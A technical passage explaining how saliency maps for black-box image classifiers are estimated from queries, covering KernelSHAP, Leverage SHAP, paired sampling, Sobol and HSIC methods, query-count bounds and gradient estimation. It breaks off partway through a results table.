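The Shapley formula requires all $2^d$ answers. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a regression much like LIME's has the Shapley values as its exact solution, provided that a subset of $s$ visible regions has the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the empty image and the full one, so the fit must match both exactly. In practice, the explainer sets $\beta_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and requires the feature weights to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Lundberg and Lee call this method KernelSHAP. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is their name for Shapley values used in this way.

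For the goldfish, $d = 3$. A subset with one visible region has a weight of $2/(3 \times 1 \times 2) = 1/3$, and a subset with two has $2/(3 \times 2 \times 1) = 1/3$. All six partial subsets therefore weigh the same. The scores 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 fit them as follows:

| Regions shown | Classifier's output | Weighted sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
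| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| B and C | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The scores must add up to 0.90, so raising one means lowering another. Such a shift can improve the fit unless both regions have the same total error over the subsets that contain them. Here the total is −0.40 for every region, so no shift helps and these scores are the solution.

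With more regions, the weights favour subsets that are almost empty or almost full. If an explainer draws masks for 50 superpixels in proportion to these weights, about 23% of the masks will show only one superpixel or hide only one. Coin flips would almost never produce such a mask. Rashid and colleagues point out that LIME's coin flips mostly produce subsets of the sizes at which each individual subset counts least in the Shapley formula.

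### Sampling orders instead of subsets

Permutation sampling is the other main way to estimate Shapley values. The explainer starts from the empty image, reveals the regions one at a time in a random order, and queries the classifier after each step. It credits each change in the output to the region it has just revealed. It then repeats this with new orders and averages each region's credits to get the estimate. The credits from each order add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty images, so the averages satisfy efficiency however few orders the explainer uses.

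Revealing 50 superpixels one at a time takes 50 queries, so 1,000 queries cover only 20 complete orders, and each score averages 20 contributions. Each answer helps measure only two of these contributions, that of the superpixel just revealed and that of the next one. In a regression, every mask shows or hides each of the 50 superpixels, so all 1,000 answers help determine every weight.

Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with permutation sampling on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used 3 out of 100. KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates with the same number of queries. The comparison somewhat favoured KernelSHAP, because their permutation method sampled separately for each feature instead of reusing the model's answers from one feature to the next in an ordering. They also added a penalty to KernelSHAP's regression that suits sparse models.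 In an earlier version of this work, *An Unexpected Unity Among Methods for Interpreting Model Predictions* (2016), they noted that permutation sampling works well for small or nearly linear models.

KernelSHAP's estimates have a small bias that disappears as the number of queries grows. Rozemberczki and colleagues cite a study in which an unbiased version had much higher variance, so removing the bias is rarely worth it. Paired sampling and Leverage SHAP improve the choice of masks. FastSHAP instead trains a network in advance to output the scores.

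### What a weighted sum cannot show

A second classifier might give the image a "goldfish" probability of 0.05, plus 0.60 if the head is visible, 0.20 if the tail is and 0.10 if the bowl is. Its Shapley values are also 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, so its saliency map is identical to the original classifier's. But when only the tail is visible, the second classifier outputs 0.25, while the original outputs 0.05, the same as for an empty image. A reader can't tell from the map that the original classifier uses the tail only together with the head.

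Lundberg and Lee's own user study contains a more extreme case, a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1. When participants divided the credit themselves, their answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME. But someone who saw only the two values of 1 would probably conclude that each symptom raises the score slightly, when removing either one would raise it from 2 to 5.

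Interaction indices give a separate score to each pair of regions. For two regions $i$ and $j$, the Shapley interaction index averages the difference

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

over the sets $S$ of other regions, with weights similar to those in the Shapley formula. In the goldfish image, this difference is 0.40 for head and tail whether or not the bowl is visible, and zero for the other two pairs. The index therefore shows the joint effect that the map hides. For fever and cough it is −8.

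Estimating interactions takes many queries. Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, so a regression that includes them has 1,275 weights, more than LIME's default 1,000 queries can determine without further assumptions. Each interaction estimate also compares four outputs instead of two, which usually makes it noisier. Interactions among three regions would add 19,600 weights. Some LIME variants capture interactions by replacing the weighted sum with a different model. Knab and colleagues list QLIME, which fits a quadratic model, and LIMEtree, which fits regression trees.

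### What should replace a missing region?

The calculations so far have taken $v(S)$ as given, and the axioms specify only how to share out the gain once $v$ is defined. Researchers mainly use three definitions, which differ in how they fill the missing regions. The first uses a fixed baseline, such as grey. Marginal removal uses content from other images in the dataset, regardless of what remains visible, and averages the classifier's outputs. Conditional removal also averages the outputs, but only over fills that are plausible given the visible regions.

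The polar bears from Dabkowski and Gal's example show how much this can matter. Suppose that half of the photographs in a dataset show a bear on snow and the other half show neither. The classifier outputs 1 for "polar bear" if there is snow and 0 if there is none, and it ignores the bear completely. For a photograph with both, the Shapley values are:

| Missing regions | Nothing visible | Snow only | Bear only | Both | Score for snow | Score for bear |
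|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal removal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional removal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under conditional removal, a visible bear implies that the hidden background is snow, so the bear gets half the credit. A developer who saw that map would have no reason to suspect the classifier ignores the bear. A white baseline could be even worse, because if the classifier took the white fill for snow, it would output 1 every time and both scores would be zero.

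*Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with a table of personal data. With a baseline of all zeros, a man's gender has a score of 0 if the table codes men as 0, but −10 if it codes men as 1, even though the model and its prediction are the same either way. Averaging over many fills makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary value, but it takes several queries per mask and requires data that a person with only query access may not have.

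Conditional removal avoids unnatural inputs, such as the polar bear on a city street that marginal removal may produce. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the axioms of probability, and show that its scores measure how much information each feature carries. But two years later, in the survey they co-wrote with Chen, the same three researchers warned that conditional removal spreads credit to correlated features that the model doesn't use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also lists sensitivity to correlated features among the known limitations of Shapley-based explanations.

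In the polar bear example, the conditional map is unfaithful. It correctly shows how informative the bear is about the classifier's output, but a person looking for shortcuts wants to know what the classifier used. Marginal removal shows this better if the classifier behaves sensibly on unnatural images, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values through conditional removal, then made the computation practical by assuming that features are independent, which turns conditional removal into marginal removal. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two generally agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph almost never are. Conditional removal for images therefore needs another model, either to generate plausible fills or to predict the classifier's output from the visible part, and that model's errors also affect the map.

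## How many queries does an accurate explanation need?

A classifier that handles 100 images a second takes 80 seconds to answer RISE's 8,000 queries and ten seconds to answer LIME's 1,000. Explaining every frame of a video at 25 frames a second would require 200,000 queries a second with RISE and 25,000 with LIME, but this classifier can answer only four per frame. Faster hardware shortens these times, but RISE still took 0.67 seconds in the recent benchmark, about 17 times as long as a video frame lasts.

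A better method could lower these numbers, but not indefinitely, because each answer from the classifier provides a limited amount of information.

### The explanation as a message

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, try to calculate this limit with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. They treat the correct explanation as a message that the explainer has to decode. The explainer sends masks into the channel and gets back the classifier's noisy outputs. If the message contains more bits than all the outputs together can carry, no decoding method can recover it reliably.

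A sparse explanation lists the $k$ parts that matter out of $d$. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ such lists, so it takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits to single one out. If a query carries at most $C$ bits, the number of queries $T$ must satisfy

$$T > \frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k} \approx \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k}.$$

A dense explanation gives every part a weight. If the weights lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the explainer wants each of them to within $\delta$, the condition becomes

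$$T > \frac{d}{C}\log_2\frac{B}{\delta}.$$

With $C$ fixed, doubling the number of parts doubles the dense bound but adds only $k/C$ queries to the approximate sparse bound. Karakaya and Ercetin use this difference to explain why LIME's sparse fit can succeed with query budgets too small for KernelSHAP, which estimates every weight.

RISE uses a 7 by 7 grid. If exactly five of its 49 cells matter, there are 1,906,884 possible answers, so identifying the right one takes 20.9 bits. Identifying ten important cells on a 14 by 14 grid takes 54 bits. If each query provides half a bit, the explainer needs at least about 42 queries for the coarse grid and 108 for the fine one. A dense explanation of the coarse grid, which gives every cell a weight accurate to within a twentieth of $B$, takes 212 bits and therefore at least 424 queries.

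Even at 42 queries per frame, video would require 1,050 queries a second, ten times what the classifier above can handle. But 42 is a small fraction of the 1,000 or 8,000 queries that LIME and RISE use. If the half-bit figure is realistic, they need most of those queries because of how they use the answers and because they produce more than a list of five cells.

### Tests on artificial classifiers

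To see how close real procedures come to the limit, Karakaya and Ercetin simulated a classifier with 12 features, of which two affected the output. Each output was a weighted sum of the visible features plus Gaussian noise. There are 66 possible pairs, so the explanation holds about six bits. They gave the same masks and outputs to three decoders:

- an exhaustive search, which fits every pair and keeps the best
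- Lasso, the sparse regression associated with LIME
- ordinary least squares on all 12 features, which stands in for KernelSHAP

The exhaustive search began to succeed near the calculated limit. Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. For some query budgets, the outputs therefore contained enough information to identify the pair, but the usual regressions failed to find it. Exhaustive search is impractical, however, because finding ten important cells on a 14 by 14 grid would require about 18 quadrillion fits.

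In another experiment, Karakaya and Ercetin kept the number of queries, $T$, at 300 and divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more superpixels. The simulated classifier added up the brightness inside a rectangle around the face, again with Gaussian noise. They used regression to produce a map, whose correlation with the true region stayed high while the number of superpixels was well below $T/2$, or 150. The correlation dropped quickly as the number approached and passed $T$.

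They attribute this drop to the explanation containing more information than the queries can supply. A simpler reading is that a regression becomes unreliable when it has nearly as many unknown weights as answers. The limit of half a bit per query would still permit a correct map if the face covered a tenth of 300 superpixels, because identifying those 30 takes 137 bits, which is less than half a bit per query. Whatever the cause, the drop is a reason to avoid dividing an image into hundreds of superpixels on LIME's default query budget.

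### What counts as noise

How many bits a query carries depends on the noise. For a given mask, Karakaya and Ercetin use the formula

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z^T\Phi)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is the mask, $\Phi$ is the list of weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The numerator measures how much the output would vary across the possible explanations. Half a bit therefore means that signal and noise are equally strong. If the signal's variance is 15 times that of the noise, a query carries two bits, and the bounds for the two grids fall from 42 and 108 to about 10 and 27.

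An ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same image, so it has no random noise. Most of what the theory counts as noise is misfit, the gap between the classifier's output and the best weighted sum. Karakaya and Ercetin model this gap as Gaussian noise and justify the choice as the worst case, which gives the lowest capacity. But a proof that no explainer can succeed with too few queries must use the highest capacity a query could have. If real misfit lowers capacity less than Gaussian noise does, an explainer may succeed with fewer queries than the bound allows.

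As noise and misfit approach zero, the capacity grows without limit and the bound approaches zero. Suppose three regions add exactly 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to the output if they matter, and nothing if they don't. A single query with the full image reveals which ones matter, because every combination has a different sum. An output of 0.5, for example, can only come from the regions that add 0.1 and 0.4.

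The 12-feature experiment is already close to this extreme. At its noise level of 0.1, the formula allows up to 3.8 bits per query, so the bound is only two queries. But two queries are too few in practice, because many pairs of features could reproduce both outputs exactly with suitable weights. Part of the information in each output is about the size of the weights and does not help identify the features.

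The bound is better justified when the explainer receives only the top label and records whether it changed. Each answer then carries at most one bit, regardless of noise, so the two grids need at least about 21 and 54 queries.

Karakaya and Ercetin also simulated misfit directly, by adding interactions between features and removing the noise. With fewer queries than features, both regressions kept picking wrong features even when the interactions were weaker than the individual effects. This is a limit of fitting a weighted sum, and an explainer that also modelled the interactions might do better. None of the experiments queried a trained image classifier, so it is still unknown how many bits such a query carries.

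### Leverage SHAP

A lower bound rules out small budgets but doesn't show that any particular budget is enough. Musco and Witter (2024) prove that a given budget is enough to estimate Shapley values accurately in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. They keep KernelSHAP's regression and change only how the explainer draws the masks.

Leverage scores measure how much influence each data point has on the fit of a regression. Musco and Witter prove that a mask showing $s$ of the $d$ parts has a score of exactly $1/\binom{d}{s}$, so there is no need to calculate the scores of all $2^d$ masks individually. The scores of all masks of one size add up to one, so we can sample masks in proportion to their scores by picking a size from 1 to $d-1$ with equal probability, then picking a random set of that size.

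With 50 superpixels, about 4% of the masks then show only one superpixel or hide only one, compared with 23% under KernelSHAP's own weights. The regression corrects for the changed proportions, so both methods would give the same Shapley values with unlimited queries.

The number of queries that suffices is of the order of

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

With probability $1-\delta$, the regression's squared error is then at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure, not the precision of a weight. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of parts, but it still isn't small. With 50 superpixels and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, the second term alone is 5,000, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it, so a user can't set a query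 budget from the theorem.

The experiments are more informative for practical budgets. Musco and Witter used eight tabular datasets and tree-based models, for which a fast algorithm gives the exact Shapley values. With 5 to 160 queries per feature, Leverage SHAP had on average half the squared error of the KernelSHAP implementation in the widely used SHAP library. Its error was as low as 5% of KernelSHAP's on one small dataset, but between 49% and 75% on the four largest. Squared sampling error normally halves when the number of queries doubles, so Leverage SHAP saves roughly half the queries with a small change in the code, though this is far from enough for video.

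### Accurate overall, wrong about the bowl

The guarantee applies to the regression's total error, which can be small even when the estimate for one part is far off. In the goldfish image, for example, the weighted sum has a squared error of 0.16, the smallest possible, when it uses the exact Shapley values of 0.60 (head), 0.20 (tail) and 0.10 (bowl).

Changing the scores to 0.60, 0.14 and 0.16 raises the squared error to 0.174, which is 9% above the minimum, so these scores satisfy the guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But the bowl's score is 60% too high, and the bowl now outranks the tail.

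Musco and Witter also derive a bound on the scores themselves:

$$\|\phi - \tilde\phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

The left side is the sum of the squared errors over all parts, where $\phi$ denotes the true scores and $\tilde\phi$ the estimates. The factor $\gamma$ measures the misfit of the best weighted sum relative to the variation that sum explains. It is zero for a classifier that adds up its parts, and about 0.57 for the goldfish. On the four smallest datasets, its median ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. When Musco and Witter constructed functions with a larger $\gamma$, all the methods became less accurate, so strong interactions make Shapley values harder to estimate as well as to interpret.

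The bound still covers only the sum, so a part with a small score can have a large relative error. Better sampling cannot fix this. Suppose one function returns zero for every combination of parts, and another does so for all but one combination. Only the first function's Shapley values are all zero. A method that guaranteed the relative error of every score would have to tell the two functions apart, and with queries alone this could mean trying all $2^d$ combinations. Small scores in a saliency map are therefore much less reliable than large ones.

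### Querying the opposite mask too

Leverage SHAP and the SHAP library both use paired sampling. Whenever they query the model with a mask, they also query it with the complementary mask, which shows exactly the parts the first one hides.

In the goldfish image, the head alone gives an output of 0.45, while the tail and bowl together give 0.15. The difference, 0.30, equals the head's Shapley value minus those of the other two regions, $0.60 - 0.20 - 0.10$. Querying the full and empty images shows that the three values add up to 0.90, so the head's value is $(0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60$. These four queries give the head's value without error.

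This works even though the head and tail together produce a joint gain of 0.40, which the Shapley values split into 0.20 each. If a mask keeps both regions on the same side, one image of the pair shows both and the other shows neither, so the difference contains the whole 0.40, the sum of the two shares. If the mask separates them, neither image produces the joint gain, and the two shares cancel in the difference. Pairwise interactions therefore cause no error, but interactions among three or more parts still do.

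Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling recovers the exact values when all interactions are pairwise. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extended this to any classifier by proving that paired sampling produces the same estimates as a larger regression with an extra weight for every pair of parts. For 50 superpixels, the larger regression has 1,275 weights, but paired sampling still requires fitting only 50. If a classifier had only pairwise interactions, 100 queries could determine all 50 scores, using 49 suitable pairs of masks and the full and empty images.

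In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing reduced the squared error more than the new sampling rule did. On Communities, the dataset with the largest errors, ten queries per feature gave these average errors relative to the squared size of the true scores:

| Sampling rule | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP weights | 0.118 | 0.026 |
| Leverage scores | 0.067 | 0.014 |

Pairing divides the error by more than four in both rows, while the sampling rule roughly halves it in both columns.

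Pairing isn't certain to help, because each pair uses two queries that could have gone to two unrelated masks. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) acknowledges this, but paired sampling was more accurate on every dataset it tested with 10,000 samples. For a related family of estimators, *Adalina* (2026) gives an exact condition for pairing to reduce error and shows that pairing can increase error otherwise. For KernelSHAP, the evidence clearly favours pairing.

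### A guarantee for KernelSHAP itself

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof of how accurate KernelSHAP is with a finite number of queries, eight years after the method came into use. The same theorem covers Leverage SHAP. In the worst case, KernelSHAP's query bound is higher than Leverage SHAP's by a factor of about $\log d$, but for some classifiers it is lower by a factor of up to $d/\log d$.

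Either KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP can have the better bound, depending on where the weighted sum fits badly. KernelSHAP has the advantage when the misfit is concentrated on masks that show or hide only a few parts, because it sends more of its queries to those masks. Since the location of the misfit isn't known in advance, Chen and colleagues propose a compromise between the two sampling rules, whose bound is never worse than Leverage SHAP's by more than a constant factor.

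No rule was best in every experiment. The experiments also included two sets of small images, with 64 and 3,072 features, and produced more accurate values than the SHAP library. But the models being explained were again built from decision trees, and the theorem does not cover paired sampling, which was tested only in experiments. Confidence in the accuracy of KernelSHAP as people actually run it, on a neural network and with paired masks, still rests mainly on experience.

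### Different seeds, different maps

Users mostly notice estimation error when they rerun the same explainer with a new random seed and the map changes. On Communities, a relative squared error of 0.014 means the scores as a whole are off by about 12% of their size, so two independent runs would differ by roughly 17%. Two runs of KernelSHAP without pairing would differ by almost half.

LIME has the same problem. *S-LIME* (2021) describes a test that ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a model trained on breast-cancer data, listing the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and the others varied considerably. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's maps for images often changed when only the random seed changed, and also depended on the number of samples.

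Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested whether RISE maps for ResNet-50 converge. They made three maps of each image with independent sets of 32,768 masks, about four times the usual number, and counted the maps as converged if they differed by less than a set threshold. Only 389 of 1,000 images passed. For one image that passed, some of the maps still differed by more than the threshold after 8,000 masks.

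The figure of 389 depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set the threshold at the peak of the distribution of distances for 1,000 sampled images, so a large share of images was almost bound to fail. But they checked by eye that this threshold gave sensible results, and their goldfish photograph shows that the failures can be real, since its three maps disagreed even after 32,768 masks. When they lowered the chance of keeping each grid cell from 50% to 10%, the maps converged, but only near the end of the budget.

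One possible reason is that half of the image was almost always enough for the classifier. In the extreme case, if a classifier returned 0.9 for every mask, the true map would be flat, but RISE's scores would still vary with how often the masks happened to keep each cell. The standard error would be about 0.010 with 8,000 masks and 0.005 with 32,768. These differences are small, but software usually stretches a map to the full colour range, which would turn them into bright and dark patches that change with every seed.

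A user can check for this without extra queries by splitting the masks into two random halves and making a map from each. For RISE, half the difference between the two maps shows the typical size of the error in the combined map. A bright region is probably noise if it appears in only one map. A region that appears in both is probably not noise, but it may still be an effect of the baseline, which both halves share.

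## How can one image be explained with fewer queries?

Leverage SHAP and paired sampling make KernelSHAP more accurate by choosing better masks, but they fix their sampling rule before the first query and still fit a weighted sum. An explainer can also spread its masks more evenly, use the classifier's early outputs to choose later queries, estimate the gradient instead of hiding regions, or fit a more flexible model to the outputs. None of the studies discussed here tests all four options on the same images. Some also compare a new method using few queries with RISE using many, so their results can't show which method makes better use of each query.

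### Masks that cover the possibilities evenly

Sobol indices are a tool from physics and economics for finding out how much of the variation in a model's output is due to each input. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied them to images. Their explainer changes every region at random and measures how much of the variance in the class probability $f$ depends on region $i$:

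$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\sim i}\left[\mathrm{Var}_i(f)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The numerator of region $i$'s total index is the variance of the output when only region $i$ changes, averaged over the settings of the other regions. The total index includes the region's interactions with other regions, while a first-order index counts only its separate effect.

If each region of the goldfish image is equally likely to be visible or hidden, the eight outputs have a variance of 0.1125. The total indices are 0.89 for the head, 0.18 for the tail and 0.02 for the bowl. The tail's first-order index is 0.09, so half of its influence depends on the head. Because variance squares the size of an effect, the tail scores eight times as much as the bowl in total index but only twice as much in Shapley values.

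The explainer estimates the indices in three steps:

1. It draws two lists of $N$ masks, A and B.
2. For each region $i$, it copies list A but takes the value for region $i$ from list B. This gives a third list, $C^{(i)}$.
3. It queries the classifier with all these masks and computes

$$\hat S_{T_i} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(f(A_j) - f(C^{(i)}_j)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the answers to list A. With $d$ regions, the procedure takes $N(d+2)$ queries. Fel and colleagues used an 11 by 11 grid and $N = 32$, for a total of 3,936.

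Their masks also dim regions by varying amounts and come from a quasi-random sequence, which fills the range evenly, without the clusters and gaps of ordinary random numbers. This largely avoids the chance imbalances that add noise to RISE, where one region may stay visible more often than another.

Fel and colleagues compared how quickly the Sobol method and RISE converge on 500 ImageNet images, using the same number of queries and a 7 by 7 grid for both. They measured the rank correlation between each method's map and the map the same method produced after 10,000 queries. After 1,000 queries, the correlation was 0.80 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000 queries, it was 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE. Because each method had its own reference map, the test measures how quickly a method converges but not whether its final map is faithful. RISE's reference map was probably still noisy,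 because Brunke and colleagues found that many RISE maps had not converged after 32,768 masks.

The total index ignores the sign of an effect, so a region that lowers the class probability when visible gets the same positive score as one that raises it. This matters in photographs with several kinds of object, where hiding a competing object can change the output most. A signed variant hides each region once, which requires one more query per region, and applies the sign of the resulting change to the region's score. It raised VGG16's pointing game accuracy on PASCAL VOC from 87.7% to 89.8%. But on ImageNet, where most photographs show a single object, it worsened ResNet50V2's deletion score from 0.121 to 0.145.

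### One set of answers for every region

The Sobol procedure is still wasteful, because each query in list $C^{(i)}$ helps to score only region $i$. *Making Sense of Dependence* replaces variance with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that uses every answer for every region. The explainer divides the answers into those from masks that show the region and those from masks that hide it, then measures how much the two groups differ. For masks that keep each region with probability 1/2, the score is proportional to

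$$\mathbb{E}[l(y_1, y_1')] + \mathbb{E}[l(y_0, y_0')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[l(y_1, y_0)].$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_1'$ are outputs with the region visible, $y_0$ and $y_0'$ are outputs with it hidden, and $l$ is a similarity measure that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two outputs grows. If hiding the region doesn't change the distribution of outputs, the terms cancel and the score is zero.

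For an error of the same order, HSIC needs $p$ queries and the Sobol procedure needs $p(d+2)$. With $d = 49$ regions, Sobol needs 51 times as many, although the constants differ. On ResNet50, HSIC took 0.96 seconds per image with 764 masks, compared with 5.3 seconds for Sobol and 8.4 for RISE. HSIC's deletion score was better than RISE's (0.106 against 0.114) and its insertion score was worse (0.470 against 0.554), but the budgets were unequal. In an equal-budget test on 100 images, HSIC approached its 13,000-query map much faster than the other two methods did theirs.

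On YOLOv4, a network that locates objects in photographs, HSIC beat a version of RISE on insertion and lost on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* suggests that RISE does better on insertion because its maps are more spread out, which does not fit this result. HSIC took a total of 34 seconds per image and the RISE version took 155, but the RISE version used 5,000 masks, so this comparison was also unequal.

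Like the total Sobol index, HSIC has no sign. It can also miss a region that matters only through an interaction. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 if exactly one of two regions is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Half of the outputs are 0.9 whether the first region is visible or hidden, so its HSIC score is zero, while its total Sobol index is 1. A second HSIC formula scores pairs of regions without further queries. In a photograph of a puma, the pair of patches showing the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the best single patch, showing the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. This example comes from a hand-picked set, and many images had no significant interactions.

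### Subdividing only the regions that matter

The methods described so far can generate all their masks before the first query. A coarse-to-fine search instead hides large regions first, then examines only the important ones more closely. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) calls its version Hierarchical Perturbation. After each round, the method sets a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the current saliency map and subdivides the regions above it.

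Suppose a search of this kind starts with 16 regions of 56 by 56 pixels, and in each round the four most important regions are each split into four. After four rounds the smallest cells are 7 pixels wide, and the search has used 64 queries plus one for the original image. Hiding every 7-pixel cell separately would take 1,024 queries. *Believe The HiPe* reports better saliency maps than RISE's from far fewer masks, and speeds an order of magnitude higher than existing methods.

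The savings depend on the first round finding the right places. In the photograph of two goldfish, the classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.90 as long as one fish is visible. Suppose a water plant in the corner also contributes 0.04. If the fish are in different regions, hiding either one changes nothing, while hiding the plant lowers the output by 0.04. The threshold is then 0.02, and the search uses all its remaining queries on the plant. The finished map is sharp but shows only the plant, even though the two fish account for nearly all of the probability.

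Fel and colleagues describe the same problem with a face, which the classifier may still identify when an eye or the mouth is hidden, but not when both are. Starting from an empty image would find both goldfish, because revealing either one alone raises the output sharply. It would miss the tail of the single goldfish, because the tail adds nothing until the head is visible. Hiding several regions at once in the first round protects against both errors, but it takes more queries, so the method saves fewer overall. Each round also can't start until the results of the previous one are in.

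### Choosing the next query by its uncertainty

An explainer can also direct its queries to whatever it is least sure about. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) presents Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. For a weighted sum with Gaussian errors, standard theory gives the uncertainty of the weights as

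$$\Sigma = s^2\left(Z^\top \Pi Z + \lambda I\right)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the masks so far, $\Pi$ holds their kernel weights, $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty and $s^2$ measures the misfit. The uncertainty about the answer to a new mask $z$ is then $z^\top \Sigma z$ plus the misfit. The explainer can query the mask for which $z^\top \Sigma z$ is largest.

The same calculation gives a stopping rule. The range for a weight shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so if 200 queries estimate it to within 0.10, estimating it to within 0.05 will take about 800. The user can decide whether the added accuracy justifies 600 more queries. But the range covers only estimation error, so a narrow range does not mean the map is faithful.

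*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* asked 31 people to identify handwritten digits after hiding the pixels that BayesLIME or LIME had marked as most important. People misread 30.7% of the digits when BayesLIME chose the pixels and 25.7% when LIME did, so BayesLIME's pixels were slightly more informative. The study used each method's best explanation from a wide range of query budgets, so it doesn't measure how many queries BayesLIME saves.

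The classifier's answers affect $\Sigma$ only through $s^2$, which scales the uncertainty of every mask equally, so for fixed settings the explainer would choose the same masks whatever the classifier returned. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice depend on the answers by using a Gaussian process, which predicts the answer to a new mask from its similarity to earlier ones. Two masks are less similar the more regions they treat differently, and some regions have more weight than others. The explainer relearns these weights after every query, so a region that turns out to matter influences which mask comes next.

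Shapley values are a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs for all possible masks. A Gaussian process that predicts those outputs with known uncertainty therefore also gives the uncertainty of the Shapley values. ShaplEIG picks the mask that is expected to reduce this uncertainty most, rather than the mask whose output is most uncertain. In tests with 8 to 101 parts, including explanations of vision models, Rundel and colleagues found that it worked better than existing estimators when only a few queries were allowed.

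ShaplEIG is slower between queries because it refits its model and searches for the best mask before each one, so the user can't send queries in batches. Rundel and colleagues designed it for cases where a single query takes a lot of computation, such as retraining a model on part of its data. For a classifier that returns a prediction in ten milliseconds, sending several hundred more random masks may well be quicker.

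### Estimating the gradient from queries

As mentioned earlier, changing one input value at a time approximates the gradient with $d+1$ queries for $d$ values:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_j) - f(x)}{h}.$$

Here $e_j$ selects value $j$ and $h$ is a small step. Changing all the values at once in a random direction looks much cheaper. Let $u$ be a list of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from a normal distribution. For a small step $\sigma$ and a gradient $g$,

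$$\frac{f(x+\sigma u) - f(x)}{\sigma}\,u \approx (g^\top u)\,u.$$

The right-hand side equals $u u^\top g$. The average of $u u^\top$ is the identity matrix, so the right-hand side averages to $g$. A single random direction therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the entire gradient, apart from the error of the linear approximation.

But the estimate is extremely noisy. Its expected squared length is $(d+2)\|g\|^2$, so averaging over $n$ directions leaves a relative squared error of

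$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = \frac{d+1}{n}.$$

The number of queries needed for a given accuracy still grows in proportion to the number of input values. With 5,000 queries, the estimate for a small handwritten digit of 784 pixels has an error of 0.16 and a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the true gradient, so it points in nearly the right direction. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, the same number of queries gives an error of 54 and a similarity of 0.14, so the estimate is mostly noise.

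*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) builds an explainer called GEEX on this kind of estimate. It also addresses a weakness of the exact gradient, which is close to zero even for important pixels when a classifier is almost certain, because small changes then barely affect the output. Integrated gradients, a method that requires access to gradients, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the original. Each pixel's score is its average gradient times its difference from the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference in output between the two images.

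GEEX does the same with estimated gradients. Each query is a random point on the path with random noise added, so all the queries contribute to one average along the whole path. For large photographs, Cai and Wunder also blur the noise slightly so that neighbouring pixels change together. This makes the effect of a small pattern easier to detect, but it also makes the map a less exact estimate of the gradient.

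Each query-only method had 5,000 queries per image. The scores below are the average proportional drop in class probability as pixels are removed in order of importance, so higher is better.

| Method | Handwritten digits, black fill | ImageNet, blurred fill | ImageNet, noise fill |
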